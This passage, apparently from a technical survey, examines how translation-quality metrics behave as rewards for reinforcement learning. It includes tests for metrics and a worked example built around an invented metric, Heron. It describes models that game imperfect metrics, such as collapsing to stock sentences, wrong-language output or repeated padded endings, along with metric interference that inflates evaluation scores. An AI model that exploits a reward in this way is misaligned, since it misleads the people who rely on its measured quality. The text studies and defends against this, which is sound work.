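The first distortion makes scores coarse, like star ratings. With $g=5$, scores of 0.32 and 0.48 both become 0.4. The second adds random noise. The researchers fitted $\sigma(s)$ to 7,200 sentences that several people had rated, and $\lambda=1$ reproduces the spread in those ratings. The third, skew, imitates raters who are consistently harsher or more generous than experts.

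Human ratings were very noisy. On a scale from 0 to 100, their fitted standard deviation was about 26 points for a translation with a true score of 40 or 60. With only one rating each, a translation with a true score of 40 would be rated above one with a true score of 60 about 29 per cent of the time.

The models still improved under all three distortions. With realistic settings, Nguyen and colleagues found no significant loss in reward during training or accuracy on held-out text, compared with undistorted ratings. So a reward can agree rather poorly with the true score on single sentences and still be good enough to train on.

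The experiment's design helps explain this tolerance. The researchers drew fresh noise for each rating, so the errors could cancel out. A rater who is equally harsh towards every translation also still ranks them correctly. None of the distortions consistently overrates one kind of bad translation, so the result does not show that models would tolerate the systematic errors of a neural metric.

The training algorithm mattered as well. Nguyen and colleagues first tried a method in which a second network estimates the value of every possible next word, but could not get reasonable results. They succeeded when that network predicted only the expected reward, which training then subtracts from the actual reward. They argue that the first method overestimates the value of words the model rarely tries. This would cause errors in training even with a flawless metric.

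### Does the content of the reward matter?

In *On the Weaknesses of Reinforcement Learning for Neural Machine Translation* (2019), Choshen and colleagues questioned whether the model learns from the metric at all. According to *Revisiting the Weaknesses of Reinforcement Learning for Neural Machine Translation* (Kiegeland and Kreutzer, 2021), Choshen and colleagues gave every sampled translation a reward of 1, regardless of quality, and BLEU rose about as much as with a real reward. If that holds generally, a metric's agreement with people is irrelevant.

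On average, a constant reward $c$ should have no effect:

$$\mathbb{E}\big[c\,\nabla\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\big]=c\,\nabla\sum_y \pi_\theta(y\mid x)=c\,\nabla 1=0$$

But training uses samples, not averages. Each sampled word becomes more likely to be sampled again, which favours words that were already probable. Choshen and colleagues call the result peakiness and suspected that it explains the improvements credited to rewards. They also feared that training could rarely promote a word the model initially ranked low.

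Kiegeland and Kreutzer tested these claims by training Transformers to translate German talks into English, with BLEU as the reward. One model had already been trained on talks and the other on the more general WMT15 data, so the second had much more to learn. They ran each experiment three times, and the table gives the average BLEU score and standard deviation.

| Training | Model trained on talks | Model trained on WMT15 |
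|---|---|---|
| None | 34.12 | 20.35 |
| Constant reward | 34.13 ± 0.01 | 20.35 ± 0.00 |
| BLEU reward | 34.24 ± 0.04 | 22.62 ± 0.56 |
| BLEU reward, rescaled | 34.30 ± 0.10 | 23.50 ± 0.15 |
| BLEU reward minus running average | 34.40 ± 0.03 | 24.53 ± 0.26 |
| MRT with five samples | 34.68 ± 0.05 | 27.08 ± 0.09 |

For the model already trained on the material, all the differences are small, so a constant reward could seem as good as a real one. The real reward improved the other model by more than 2 points, while the constant reward did not improve it at all. Yet the constant reward made that model's predictions peakier than any other method did, so peakiness alone cannot explain the gains.

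The zero spread under the constant reward does not show that training was steady. Kiegeland and Kreutzer write that the scores deteriorated at the usual learning rate, so they probably kept the starting model each time. A learning rate ten times lower gave an average gain of only 0.09 points.

They also found that correct words could rise from the lowest ranks, especially when the model sampled more varied translations. But more variety was not always better. The WMT15 model scored 21.58 with more varied sampling and 23.82 with less, perhaps because the text was unfamiliar and most of the more unusual translations it sampled were bad.

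Under the same minimum risk training procedure, BLEURT led to a collapse while BLEU left the model almost unchanged, which is further evidence that the content of the reward matters. *Fine-Grained Reward Optimization for Machine Translation using Error Severity Mappings* (2024) also reports that the neural metric xCOMET is a better reward than lexical metrics, but that finding is about the quality of the finished models, not how steady their training was.

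The results for the WMT15 model also show that training can become steadier without the metric agreeing better with people. Rescaling maps the BLEU scores in each batch of training examples to a range from −0.5 to 0.5. It doesn't change how translations rank within the batch, so the metric agrees with human judges exactly as well as before about which translation is better. Yet with rescaling, the average result improved by 0.9 points, and the spread fell from 0.56 to 0.15.

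Before rescaling, every reward was positive or zero, so the model made even its bad samples more probable, just by less than its good ones. Negative rewards let it make bad samples less probable. Subtracting a running average works in a similar way. By the equation above, subtracting a constant leaves the average update unchanged, so the benefit must come mainly from updates that vary less. Three runs are too few to measure a spread precisely, but the improvement in the average score is larger than the noise. With preference pairs, chrF labels similarly stopped harming translation into English once the human references were removed from the pool.

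### Ranking well and spreading the scores

*What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* proved that a reward that varies little across the model's outputs can train the model slowly even if it ranks them correctly. An example with three equally probable translations and two metrics shows how much this depends on the training algorithm.

| Translation | True quality | Metric P | Metric Q |
|---|---|---|---|
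| A | 0.2 | 0.70 | 0.2 |
| B | 0.5 | 0.71 | 0.8 |
| C | 0.8 | 0.72 | 0.5 |

Metric P ranks all three correctly, and metric Q confuses the best two. Suppose the model has one adjustable number for each translation, which raises or lowers its probability. In a small step of ordinary policy-gradient training, the gain in true quality is proportional to

$$\sum_i (q_i-\bar q)(m_i-\bar m),$$

where $q_i$ and $m_i$ are the quality and the metric score of translation $i$, and $\bar q$ and $\bar m$ are their averages. The sum is 0.006 for metric P and 0.09 for metric Q. At the start of training, the less accurate metric therefore improves the model fifteen times as fast.

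GRPO reverses the result. It divides scores by their standard deviation, so metric P's narrow scores end up spread as widely as metric Q's, and metric P improves the model twice as fast as metric Q. If training continues, metric Q will also lead the model to B, which is not the best translation.

Metric P is more sensitive to noise, however, since a random error of little more than 0.01 could reverse the order of two of its scores. Which metric is better for training depends on each metric's accuracy, the spread of its scores relative to its noise, and how the algorithm uses that spread. Correlation with human judgements measures only part of this.

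### One reward in thirteen languages

Garcia-Estrada and colleagues trained NLLB-200, an open translation model for about 200 languages, with the same reward in 13 target languages. The reward is the average of CometKiwi and LaBSE. LaBSE turns the source and the translation into vectors and measures how similar the vectors are.

Before training, the researchers checked how well the reward separates good translations from bad ones. For 50 sentences per language, they ranked the human reference first, then four increasingly damaged versions of it, then nonsense, and correlated the reward with that ranking. The table shows the size of the correlation for five languages and how much the 1.3-billion-parameter model improved after training on the combined reward to translate from English.

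| Target language | LaBSE alone | CometKiwi alone | Combined | Gain in chrF++ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traditional Chinese | 0.89 | 0.87 | 0.89 | 5.03 |
| Basque | 0.90 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 2.57 |
| Tibetan | 0.89 | 0.12 | 0.87 | 1.33 |
| Arabic | 0.92 | 0.94 | 0.96 | 0.68 |
| Yoruba | 0.94 | 0.81 | 0.93 | 0.12 |

These correlations are high partly because nonsense is easy to tell apart from a reference. They also measure agreement with a constructed scale, not with human judges.

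The results in Garcia-Estrada and colleagues' paper do not support their conclusion that gains tend to be largest where the model starts out weakest and the reward separates translations best. Across all 13 languages, the rank correlation between how well the combined reward separates translations and the gain is −0.16, and without Traditional Chinese it is close to zero. The researchers leave that language out of their analysis of starting scores because NLLB-200 confuses it with Simplified Chinese. They then report a correlation of 0.67 between starting score and gain, which means that languages with higher starting scores tended to gain more. Starting scores in chrF++ are not really comparable between scripts, so this correlation may not mean much.

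The late collapses fit the warning by Ramos and colleagues better. In the long Tibetan run, all the candidates for a source came to have almost the same reward, and GRPO's division then magnified the small differences that remained. Spanish-to-Yoruba training had a similar problem. Its best checkpoint scored 0.11 points above the starting model, but by the end of training it was 3.43 points below.

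Tibetan and Yoruba are also the two languages in which CometKiwi is worst at separating good translations from bad ones. The two facts may be related. Once the candidates have similar LaBSE scores, differences in reward come largely from CometKiwi, and in Tibetan those differences have little to do with quality.

However, this evidence comes from only two languages, and NLLB-200 may simply be more fragile in languages with little training text. No run used LaBSE or CometKiwi alone, so the experiments can't show whether CometKiwi caused the collapses. How well the combined reward separates translations would not have predicted them, since it separates translations better in Yoruba than in Japanese, for which no collapse was reported.

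A reward that separated translations well did not guarantee an improvement that people could see, either. One annotator per language compared 50 pairs of translations by the smaller, 600-million-parameter model before and after training. For Traditional Chinese, the annotator preferred the trained model in 68 per cent of pairs and the original in 8 per cent. For Bengali, the reward separates translations better and chrF++ rose by almost 2 points. Yet the annotator preferred the trained model in only 20 per cent of pairs and the original in 31 per cent, a difference that could be due to chance.

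Only Cer and colleagues compared the spread of several metrics under otherwise equal conditions. In the table below, the agreement figures for their metrics come from WMT10, which tested different systems and, in some cases, different versions of the metrics.

| Study | Metric or reward | Agreement with people | Stability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cer and colleagues | BLEU | 0.89 | Spread of 0.29 BLEU over 5 runs |
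| Cer and colleagues | TERp | 0.90 | Spread of 2.53 BLEU over 5 runs |
| Cer and colleagues | METEOR, standard | 0.92 | Spread of 0.48 BLEU over 5 runs |
| Cer and colleagues | METEOR, equal weights | Not reported | Spread of 0.09 BLEU over 5 runs |
| Liu, Dahlmeier and Ng | TESLA-M | 0.93 | No repeated runs reported |
| Clark and colleagues | BLEU | Not reported | Spread of 0.1 to 0.5 BLEU over 50 to 300 runs |
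| Nguyen and colleagues | Sentence BLEU with simulated errors | Noise fitted to human ratings | No significant loss at realistic settings |
| Kiegeland and Kreutzer | BLEU, WMT15 model | Not reported | Spread of 0.56 BLEU over 3 runs |
| Kiegeland and Kreutzer | BLEU rescaled, WMT15 model | Same ranking within each batch | Spread of 0.15 BLEU over 3 runs |
| Garcia-Estrada and colleagues | LaBSE and CometKiwi | 0.86 to 0.96, on a constructed scale | Late collapse in Tibetan, late decline in Yoruba |

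## How should a metric be tested before it is used for training?

Published agreement figures are a poor guide to how training will go, so developers need to test a metric on their own model and texts. The five tests below are ordered roughly from the fewest resources needed to the most, and a bad result in one can make the rest unnecessary.

| Test | What the developer does | Result that should stop the plan |
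|---|---|---|
| Ranking | Has people score several of the base model's translations of each source | The top-scoring translation is no better than a random one |
| Known faults | Scores translations with deliberate errors | Faulty translations often outscore sound ones |
| Best of K | Picks the top-scoring translation from larger and larger pools and has people judge the picks | Human scores fall while the metric rises |
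| Training trial | Trains briefly with several seeds and tracks other measures | Other measures get worse while the metric rises |
| Human comparison | Has people compare the trial model with the base model | People do not prefer the trial model, or find more serious errors in its output |

Heron is a QE metric invented for this example, and all its figures are made up. It scores translations from 0 to 100, and a developer wants to use it as a GRPO reward for a model that translates medicine leaflets from English into German.

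### Ranking the model's own translations

The developer samples several translations of each source text from the base model, using texts from the intended domain and the same sampling settings as in training. People then score the translations. WMT's human scores can't replace this step because they cover translations by many different systems, which usually vary more than samples from one model. Agrawal, Farinhas and colleagues found that metrics are least sensitive when translations are good and similar to one another, and a strong base model produces such translations.

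Annotators should see all the translations of a source together, as in the format that *Contrastive ESA* (2026) presents.

The right statistic depends on how the developer will use the metric. For rewards and preference pairs, it is how often the metric agrees with annotators on which of two translations of a source is better. *Beyond Prompts* (2026) applies this measure to language-model judges and reports accuracy and fluency separately. The paper also measures the share of serious errors a judge detects, since a judge can agree with annotators on most pairs and still miss the worst mistakes.

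A filter needs different statistics:

$$\text{precision}=\frac{\text{good translations kept}}{\text{all translations kept}},\qquad \text{recall}=\frac{\text{good translations kept}}{\text{all good translations}}$$

Precision usually matters more when data is plentiful, because losing a good pair does little harm. But precision depends on the data as well as the metric. For example, a filter that keeps 77 per cent of good translations and 20 per cent of bad ones has a precision of 0.90 on test data that is 70 per cent good, but only 0.62 on web data that is 30 per cent good. A developer who tests a filter on clean data will therefore overestimate how clean the filtered web data will be.

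To test Heron, the developer collects human scores for five translations of each of 200 leaflet sentences. The translation with the highest Heron score also has the highest human score, alone or tied, for 45 per cent of the sentences, compared with 30 per cent expected from a random pick. The standard error is about 3.5 percentage points, so the difference is very unlikely to be due to chance. The translations with the highest Heron scores have an average human score of 83, compared with 80 for all translations.

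Heron should also outperform a sentinel metric that is given only the translation, which CometKiwi-22 failed to do at WMT25. But it does not need to match metrics that use references. Agrawal, Farinhas and colleagues found that quality estimation metrics, which use no references, often ranked translations of the same source as well as reference-based metrics did, or better.

A good test result does not rule out rare faults. If the model produces a certain stock sentence once in a thousand outputs, a sample of 1,000 translations has a 37 per cent chance of not containing it.

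### Scoring translations with known faults

The developer can create rare faults rather than wait for them to appear. A script can return the source untranslated, change numbers and names, repeat a phrase, leave out a clause or substitute an unrelated sentence. Another translation model can produce output in the wrong language. Nobody has to rate these translations, because the developer already knows what is wrong with them.

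Tests of this kind take little effort and have revealed serious faults. Peter and colleagues tested their QE filter on artificial bad pairs and found that it kept most untranslated copies. Using only 50 sentences per language, Garcia-Estrada and colleagues found that CometKiwi could barely separate good Tibetan translations from damaged ones.

Researchers also publish ready-made collections, usually called challenge sets. *DEMETR* (2022) is one for diagnosing translation metrics. Freitag, Mathur and colleagues (2024), in *Are LLMs Breaking MT Metrics?*, describe four more from WMT24:

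| Challenge set | What it contains | Finding |
|---|---|---|
| DFKI | 137,000 items covering more than 100 linguistic phenomena, English into German and Russian | MetricX-24 did best overall, but a GPT-based judge with low overall accuracy did best on German negation |
| MSLC24 | Low- and medium-quality translations, empty strings, wrong or mixed languages | Unusual outputs deserve a check before researchers adopt a new metric |
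| AfriMTE | 13 language pairs, mostly with African languages | English–Luo and English–Twi remain very difficult for metrics |
| BioMQM | Biomedical texts in 11 language pairs | Trained metrics appear to fit the kinds of text in WMT too closely |

In the DFKI set, metrics were better at detecting errors in translations by large language models than in those by older translation models. A developer should therefore test the metric on the base model's own translations, with errors deliberately added, as well as on a published set.

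Whether a test reveals a metric's fault can depend on which translations it compares. In an analysis at WMT21, COMET mostly scored correct human translations higher than versions with swapped numbers. Amrhein and Sennrich (2022), in *Identifying Weaknesses in Machine Translation Metrics Through Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding*, point out that a real candidate pool seldom contains both a perfect translation and copies of it with a single error. Instead, a metric has to rank a translation with a wrong number against another with an awkward phrase. They therefore measured how much each kind of error lowers a COMET score.

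The researchers damaged human translations between German and English and scored them with COMET, using each of 100 sampled translations in turn as the reference. The table shows the average change in score.

| Change to the human translation | German–English | English–German |
|---|---|---|
| One digit replaced | −0.024 | −0.011 |
| Whole number replaced | −0.064 | −0.040 |
| Whole name replaced | −0.122 | −0.103 |
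| Whole noun replaced | −0.320 | −0.347 |
| Source copied instead | −0.593 | −1.449 |
| Unrelated sentence instead | −1.277 | −1.560 |
| Another human translation instead | +0.022 | −0.014 |

COMET clearly penalised copies and unrelated sentences, but a wrong number lowered the score much less than a wrong noun did. The scores of two human translations of the same sentence differed by 0.111 on average, about twice the drop caused by replacing a whole number. If these differences follow a normal distribution, a translation with a wrong number would outscore a correct one by another translator about 35 per cent of the time.

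Poor references might have hidden the errors, so Amrhein and Sennrich repeated the test, scoring damaged versions of the model's own output against two human translations. The penalties grew, but changes to nouns still lowered the score about five times as much as changes to numbers.

They also retrained COMET with about 61,000 artificial examples of wrong numbers and names, roughly a tenth of its training data. This reduced the fault but did not remove it. The retrained metrics' system-level correlation with human judges on WMT20 stayed within 0.006 of the original's on average. A metric can therefore become noticeably better or worse at detecting wrong numbers while its published correlation with human judges barely changes.

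The developer of Heron compares each damaged translation with a different, sound translation of the same source. Heron's scores for sound translations of the same source have a standard deviation of 3 points.

| Damage | Average loss in Heron points | How often the damaged translation outscores a sound one |
|---|---|---|
| Unrelated sentence | 52 | 0% |
| Source copied | 41 | 0% |
| Wrong language | 38 | 0% |
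| Phrase repeated | 20 | 0% |
| Clause left out | 8 | 3% |
| Sentence added | 5 | 12% |
| Number changed | 1 | 41% |

The result in the last row should stop the plan, because a wrong dose in a leaflet is dangerous and Heron hardly lowers the score for it. Comparing each damaged translation with its own original would have missed the problem, since Heron nearly always gives the original that extra point. Suppose the developer adds a check that rejects translations whose numbers do not match the source, and Heron then passes. The developer is still worried about the added sentences but decides to go on.

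### Picking from larger and larger pools

Testing a metric on deliberately damaged translations reveals only faults that somebody thought of. To find others, the developer can generate many translations of each source, pick the one with the highest metric score and have people judge it. If the metric overrates some kind of bad translation, a larger pool is more likely to contain one. For example, a stock sentence that the model produces with a probability of 0.1 per cent appears in about 6 per cent of pools of 64 translations. Across 300 sources, about 19 pools would be expected to contain it, whereas 300 single samples would have only a 26 per cent chance of including it at all.

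The size of the pool, $K$, also determines how far selection moves the output away from the base model's usual behaviour. Let $U$ be a translation's rank under the metric, scaled so that 0 is the worst and 1 the best of everything the model can produce. For a random translation, $U$ is uniform. For the best of $K$, its density is $Ku^{K-1}$. If no scores tie, the KL divergence from the base model is therefore

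$$\int_0^1 Ku^{K-1}\log\!\big(Ku^{K-1}\big)\,du=\log K-\frac{K-1}{K}.$$

This gives 0.64 for a pool of 4, 1.84 for 16 and 3.17 for 64. In the earlier example of a stock sentence that took over the output, the KL divergence reached 6.3. Matching that would take a pool of almost 1,500. A metric can therefore pass with pools of 64 and still fail in a long training run.

Amrhein and Sennrich first noticed COMET's weakness with a test of this kind. They trained two Transformers, one for each direction between German and English, on about 5.6 million sentence pairs and sampled 100 translations per source. They used MBR decoding to pick one translation from each pool. In one German source, a musician called Green left his band in 1970. The translation picked with COMET gave the year as 1980, although most samples had the right number.

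To measure how common such errors were, they compared the numbers in each translation with those in the source and checked the mismatches by hand. They also used a program to compare the names of people with those in a human translation. The name column gives an F1 score, which combines precision and recall into a value between 0 and 100.

| Metric used to pick the translation | Wrong numbers, both directions | Names matched, German–English | Names matched, English–German |
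|---|---|---|---|
| BLEU | 4.4% | 65.1 | 62.5 |
| chrF++ | 4.6% | 67.6 | 62.4 |
| COMET trained on DA scores | 7.2% | 65.3 | 54.2 |
| COMET trained on MQM scores | 16.6% | 58.2 | 53.3 |

The version of COMET trained on MQM scores let through more than twice as many wrong numbers as the version trained on DA scores, so training on more detailed human ratings evidently did not fix the problem.

Ordinary beam search, which uses no metric, matched numbers better than any of the four. The fault was therefore hard to see in the model's usual output and became obvious only when the metric was used to choose among many samples. Amrhein and Sennrich also noticed a few nonsensical German compounds in the translations picked with COMET. The hotel text that later came to dominate the BLEURT-trained model's output also contained one.

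The experiment used only pools of 100 and no human quality scores, so it cannot show at what pool size selection starts to do harm. To find that point, a developer can draw 64 translations per source and use the first 1, 4 and 16 of them as the smaller pools. Annotators should then judge the metric's top choice from each pool without knowing which pool it came from. The same translation is often the top choice in more than one pool, so they need to judge an average of 3.25 translations per source instead of four.

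| Pool size | Average Heron score | Average human score | Picks with an added sentence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 78 | 80 | 2% |
| 4 | 81 | 83 | 3% |
| 16 | 83 | 84 | 6% |
| 64 | 85 | 80 | 15% |

With 300 sources and a standard deviation of 15 points in the paired differences, the standard error is about 0.9, so the drop from 84 to 80 is real. The German model often ends its translations with a sentence such as "Ask your doctor if you are unsure", which Heron scores too highly. Selection with Heron still improves the translations up to a pool of about 16, so the developer can try a short training run, but a long one will probably fail. The KL divergence at the peak is only a rough guide to how long training can continue, because training can also change the model in ways unrelated to the metric.

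Good results in a best-of-K test do not guarantee safe training either. Amrhein and Sennrich cite a 2022 study by Freitag and colleagues in which people preferred translations picked with BLEURT to ordinary beam-search output. BLEURT still caused a collapse when Yan and colleagues used it as a reward.

### Running a short training trial

A trial should use the planned training method and run for at least the planned number of steps. The English–German collapse under BLEURT came so late that BLEURT could have looked like a good reward in a trial of a few hundred steps. A full-length trial is often feasible, because BLEURT took 5,750 steps to peak, only 3.5 per cent of the number the model had needed for its ordinary training on reference translations.

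One training run is not enough to test a metric. If half of all runs collapse, as happened in one of the mathematics experiments that Gupta and Joshi describe, a single run has a one-in-two chance of missing the problem, and three runs have a one-in-eight chance.

During each run, the developer should score the same held-out texts at regular intervals with metrics not used in training. A sharp fall in these scores is a warning, but stable scores are only weak evidence that quality is holding up, because the metrics may share the faults of the one used for training, as Yan and colleagues warn. For example, xCOMET, a metric from a different family than MetricX, also gave 97.9 out of 100 to the Korean "translation" into Chinese that Liu and colleagues used to show a flaw in MetricX.

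Metrics built on the same language model are an especially poor check on each other. Even for translation out of English, where training on BLEURT went wrong, BLEURT's scores correlated with BERTScore's at 0.82. A developer should therefore include a lexical metric and at least one neural metric built on a different language model.

Small changes in these metrics are hard to interpret. Freitag and colleagues estimated how far apart the metric scores of two WMT24 systems must be for there to be an 80 per cent chance that their human MQM scores differ significantly.

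| Metric | English–German | English–Spanish | Japanese–Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|
| BLEU, out of 100 | 5.4 | 11 | 1.4 |
| chrF, out of 100 | 3.0 | 2.1 | 3.5 |
| COMET-22, out of 1 | 0.018 | 0.017 | 0.021 |

A one-point BLEU gain in a trial is therefore weak evidence of better translation in any of these language pairs. The thresholds also come mostly from comparisons between different systems, so they may not hold when comparing the same model before and after training on a metric.

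Simple counts can catch faults that metrics share. A language-identification program finds outputs in the wrong language, and comparing output length with source length reveals padding and omissions. Amrhein and Sennrich's number comparison takes a few lines of code.

Repeated sentences need more than one measure. One is the entropy of the outputs, which fell so far in the collapse under BLEURT. Its highest possible value for $N$ test sentences is $\log_2 N$, so entropies from test sets of different sizes are not comparable. If one output occurs $k$ times and all the others are different, the entropy is

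$$H=\log_2 N-\frac{k}{N}\log_2 k.$$

The count of the most common output gives a much earlier warning of collapse than entropy does, though entropy shows how bad the collapse is. In a test set of 3,003 sentences, a stock sentence that appears 30 times lowers the entropy of the outputs only from 11.55 to 11.50, and one that appears 300 times lowers it only to 10.73.

The model rewarded with one version of BARTScore learned to add the same ending to otherwise different translations. Neither measure detects this, so the developer has to count repeated word sequences in the outputs.

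The table shows the average of three Heron trials, measured on 1,000 different leaflet sentences.

| Measure | Base model | 1,000 steps | 4,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heron | 78 | 82 | 87 |
| COMET-22, out of 100 | 85.0 | 85.6 | 85.5 |
| chrF | 58 | 58 | 54 |
| Output length divided by source length | 1.10 | 1.11 | 1.27 |
| Wrong language | 0.1% | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| Entropy | 9.97 | 9.97 | 9.97 |
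| Outputs containing the most common eight-word sequence | 1% | 2% | 31% |

At 4,000 steps, nearly a third of the outputs contain the same advice to ask a doctor. This barely affects COMET and entropy, but it shows up in length, chrF and the count of repeated sequences. The developer rejects the long run and keeps the model from step 1,000. That model's COMET gain of 0.6 points is too small to show that it translates better than the base model.

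### Asking people about the trained model

Pombal, Guerreiro and colleagues (2025), in *Adding Chocolate to MINT*, explain why metrics cannot settle that question. They use the term metric interference for the use of the same metric, or a related one, both to improve a model and to evaluate it. A metric $\mathcal{M}$ normally gives a translation the score

$$\hat q=\mathcal{M}(x,\,h(x),\,r),$$

where $x$ is the source, $h(x)$ the model's translation and $r$ the reference. Under interference, the score becomes

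$$\hat q=\mathcal{M}(x,\,h(x;\mathcal{M}'),\,r),$$

because the translation itself now depends on a metric $\mathcal{M}'$, which may be $\mathcal{M}$ or one with similar faults. The interference is direct if the metric picks the final translation and indirect if it affects the model through training.

Pombal and colleagues studied the indirect kind by training a two-billion-parameter Gemma model on 80,000 sentence pairs from a pool of 10 million. They selected the pairs either at random or with one of three QE metrics. The English–Chinese results are below; lower MetricX scores are better.

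| Selection of training pairs | chrF | BLEURT | CometKiwi | xCOMET-QE | MetricX-QE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 24.4 | 59.7 | 67.8 | 69.5 | 3.93 |
| CometKiwi | 26.6 | 62.7 | 73.0 | 73.2 | 2.59 |
| xCOMET-QE | 26.1 | 59.1 | 68.5 | 74.8 | 3.30 |
| MetricX-QE | 24.0 | 61.9 | 72.1 | 73.8 | 2.44 |

Each of the three QE metrics gives the best score to the model trained on the data it selected. A developer who used any one of them to compare filters would therefore conclude that the same metric was the best filter. Filtering also beat random selection on most of the metrics, so that improvement is probably real.

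Direct interference caused more disagreement. Pombal and colleagues sampled 20 translations of each source text from the translation model Tower-v2-7B and picked one by MBR decoding. They compared the result with greedy decoding, which always takes the most probable next word.

| English–Chinese output | chrF | BLEU | COMET | BLEURT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy decoding | 43.2 | 44.5 | 87.2 | 72.9 |
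| Picked with COMET | 39.8 | 40.2 | 88.4 | 72.6 |
| Picked with BLEURT | 38.9 | 39.1 | 87.1 | 74.3 |

The fall in chrF and BLEU does not by itself show that the translations became worse. To isolate the effect of interference, Pombal and colleagues compared using COMET to pick outputs with replacing the model with its 70-billion-parameter version, an improvement that involved no metric. COMET and chrF changed in the same direction for more than 70 per cent of translations when the model was replaced, and for about 63 per cent when COMET picked the output. For roughly a third of the translations COMET picked, COMET rose while chrF fell.

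Selecting translations with BLEURT distorted the relation between COMET and chrF similarly but less strongly. COMET would therefore have been a biased measure of a system tuned to BLEURT. The researchers found the same kind of distortion in the relation between COMET and human scores for English–Chinese translations at WMT24, where COMET's scores were too high for a system that used COMET to select its translations.

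A language-model judge can also overrate translations that were chosen to score well on it. When Pombal and colleagues used Prometheus 2 to choose among Chinese–English translations, its average score for the output rose from 3.54 to 4.06, while COMET fell from 81.6 to 80.8 and chrF from 49.8 to 47.0. A developer who trains on a language model's scores therefore cannot use the same model in place of human evaluators for the final test.

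At WMT24, interference led automatic metrics to exaggerate the lead of Tower-v2-MBR, a clearly good system that picked its translations with COMET. According to Pombal and colleagues, the metrics ranked it first in all 11 language pairs, but human judges did not. Freitag and colleagues' MQM results include an entry called Unbabel-Tower70B, which appears to be the same system. It came third for English–German, second for English–Spanish and fifth for Japanese–Chinese, counting human translations as entries.

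The organisers sent the MQM annotators only the submissions with the best automatic scores, so tuning to a metric can help a system reach human evaluation. The recalculated agreement figures also suggest that such tuning made trained metrics less reliable at WMT25.

Pombal and colleagues tested whether a calculation could correct the bias. Their method, MintAdjust, learns to predict COMET scores from other metrics' scores on translations that no metric influenced. It then predicts the score COMET should have given the tuned system. The table shows soft pairwise accuracy on WMT24 for comparisons involving Tower-v2-MBR. The last column covers only comparisons with strong systems such as GPT-4.

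| Method | All systems | Strong systems |
|---|---|---|
| COMET | 0.828 | 0.678 |
| MetricX | 0.822 | 0.652 |
| CometKiwi | 0.822 | 0.648 |
| chrF | 0.596 | 0.456 |
| MintAdjust | 0.828 | 0.685 |

Switching from COMET to another metric did not help, even though the translations had been chosen using COMET. chrF, the metric least related to COMET, was by far the worst, because a metric can be free of COMET's bias and still score translations poorly. MintAdjust improved on COMET only slightly. Other combinations of metrics and training systems raised MintAdjust's accuracy on all systems to as much as 0.866, but the researchers compared these variants on the same test data, so part of that gain may be luck.

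The final test therefore needs people to compare the trial model's translations of new source texts with the base model's. They should see the two translations in random order, without being told which model produced which. A comparison with unrelated systems would not show whether training helped.

For Heron, translators compare 400 pairs of translations. They prefer the model from step 1,000 in 38 per cent of pairs and the base model in 27 per cent, and rate the rest as equal. A difference of that size would rarely arise by chance, so the short run probably improved the translations. The translators also find serious errors in 15 translations from the step-1,000 model and 11 from the base model, but this difference could easily be chance. Reliably detecting a rise in serious errors from 3 to 4 per cent would take more than 5,000 translations from each model. A general preference test therefore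 cannot rule out dangerous mistakes in leaflets, and the developer has to keep checking doses and other critical details separately.

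## What keeps training stable when the metric is imperfect?

A metric that fails some of these tests may still be the best one available, and developers can limit the damage from its errors in several ways. Restricting how far training can move the model helps against any systematic error, but it also limits how much the model can improve. Checking for one fault, such as output in the wrong language, limits improvement less but leaves the metric's other errors in place.

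### Keeping the model close to known translations

After BLEURT had reduced their English–German model to hotel reviews, Yan and colleagues repeated the training with a loss that also favours the human references:

$$\mathcal{L}=\lambda\,\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{MRT}}+(1-\lambda)\,\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{NLL}}$$

Here $\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{MRT}}$ is the expected metric loss, $\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{NLL}}$ is the likelihood loss on the reference, and $\lambda$ sets the balance between them. The likelihood loss penalizes collapse heavily, because a model that gives every source the same stock translation must assign the references very low probability. If the typical probability of a reference word falls from 0.3 to 0.003, the likelihood loss per word rises by $\ln 100$, or 4.6. Raising BLEURT from 0.75 to a perfect 1 would lower the metric loss by only 0.25. With $\lambda$ at 0.5, the collapse would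 increase the total loss by about 2.2.

As Yan and colleagues gave the likelihood loss more weight, the other metrics fell less and eventually stopped falling. They got the best balance with $\lambda$ at 0.4 or 0.6, where BLEU and BERTScore held steady while BLEURT, COMET and UniTE rose. Stopping the BLEURT-only run before it collapsed gave larger gains on those three metrics but lowered BLEU and BERTScore. Nobody rated the outputs, so it is unclear which model translated better.

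How well the likelihood loss anchors training depends on the quality of the references. If the data contains untranslated pairs, the model learns to copy the source text, so the developer still has to filter the data. The loss can also hold back a model that already translates better than the references.

A penalty on KL divergence needs no references, because it ties the model to the base model. For one source, the developer maximises

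$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}[m(y)]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_0),$$

where $m$ is the metric score, $\pi$ the model in training, $\pi_0$ the base model and $\beta$ the strength of the penalty. The best solution gives each translation a probability proportional to $\pi_0(y)\,e^{m(y)/\beta}$. In the earlier example, the metric gave a stock sentence 0.95, a careful translation 0.85 and a rough one 0.60. Applying the formula to those scores gives:

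| $\beta$ | Careful translation | Stock sentence | Average human score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 30% | 0.1% | 0.69 |
| 0.3 | 50% | 0.2% | 0.75 |
| 0.1 | 83% | 0.8% | 0.85 |
| 0.05 | 96% | 2.4% | 0.87 |
| 0.03 | 91% | 8.5% | 0.82 |
| 0.01 | 1% | 99% | 0.01 |

A strong penalty prevents most of the improvement, while a weak one lets the model output mostly the stock sentence. The model in the earlier example passed through these same states as it trained. A $\beta$ of 0.05 gives the same model as stopping after just under three updates, so in this simple case early stopping and a KL penalty can have the same effect. That fits the finding for general language models that a KL penalty did not improve the quality reached at a given distance from the initial model. The developer has to choose $\beta$ in advance when using a penalty, whereas early stopping requires some measure other than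 the trained metric to show when to stop.

*Rewrite to Translate, Translate to Reward* (2026) applies the KL penalty to a language model that learns to reword source sentences for a fixed translation system. The penalty discourages nonsensical rewrites that exploit the metric.

The penalty strengths that developers use in practice may be too low to stop a persistent drift. Liu and colleagues set $\beta$ to 0.01 in their runs, including the one that ended with 92.4 per cent of outputs in the wrong language. GRPO measures rewards in standard deviations of the group. As a rough guide, the formula implies that an advantage of 0.1 standard deviations would eventually multiply the odds of the higher-scoring output by $e^{10}$, or about 22,000.

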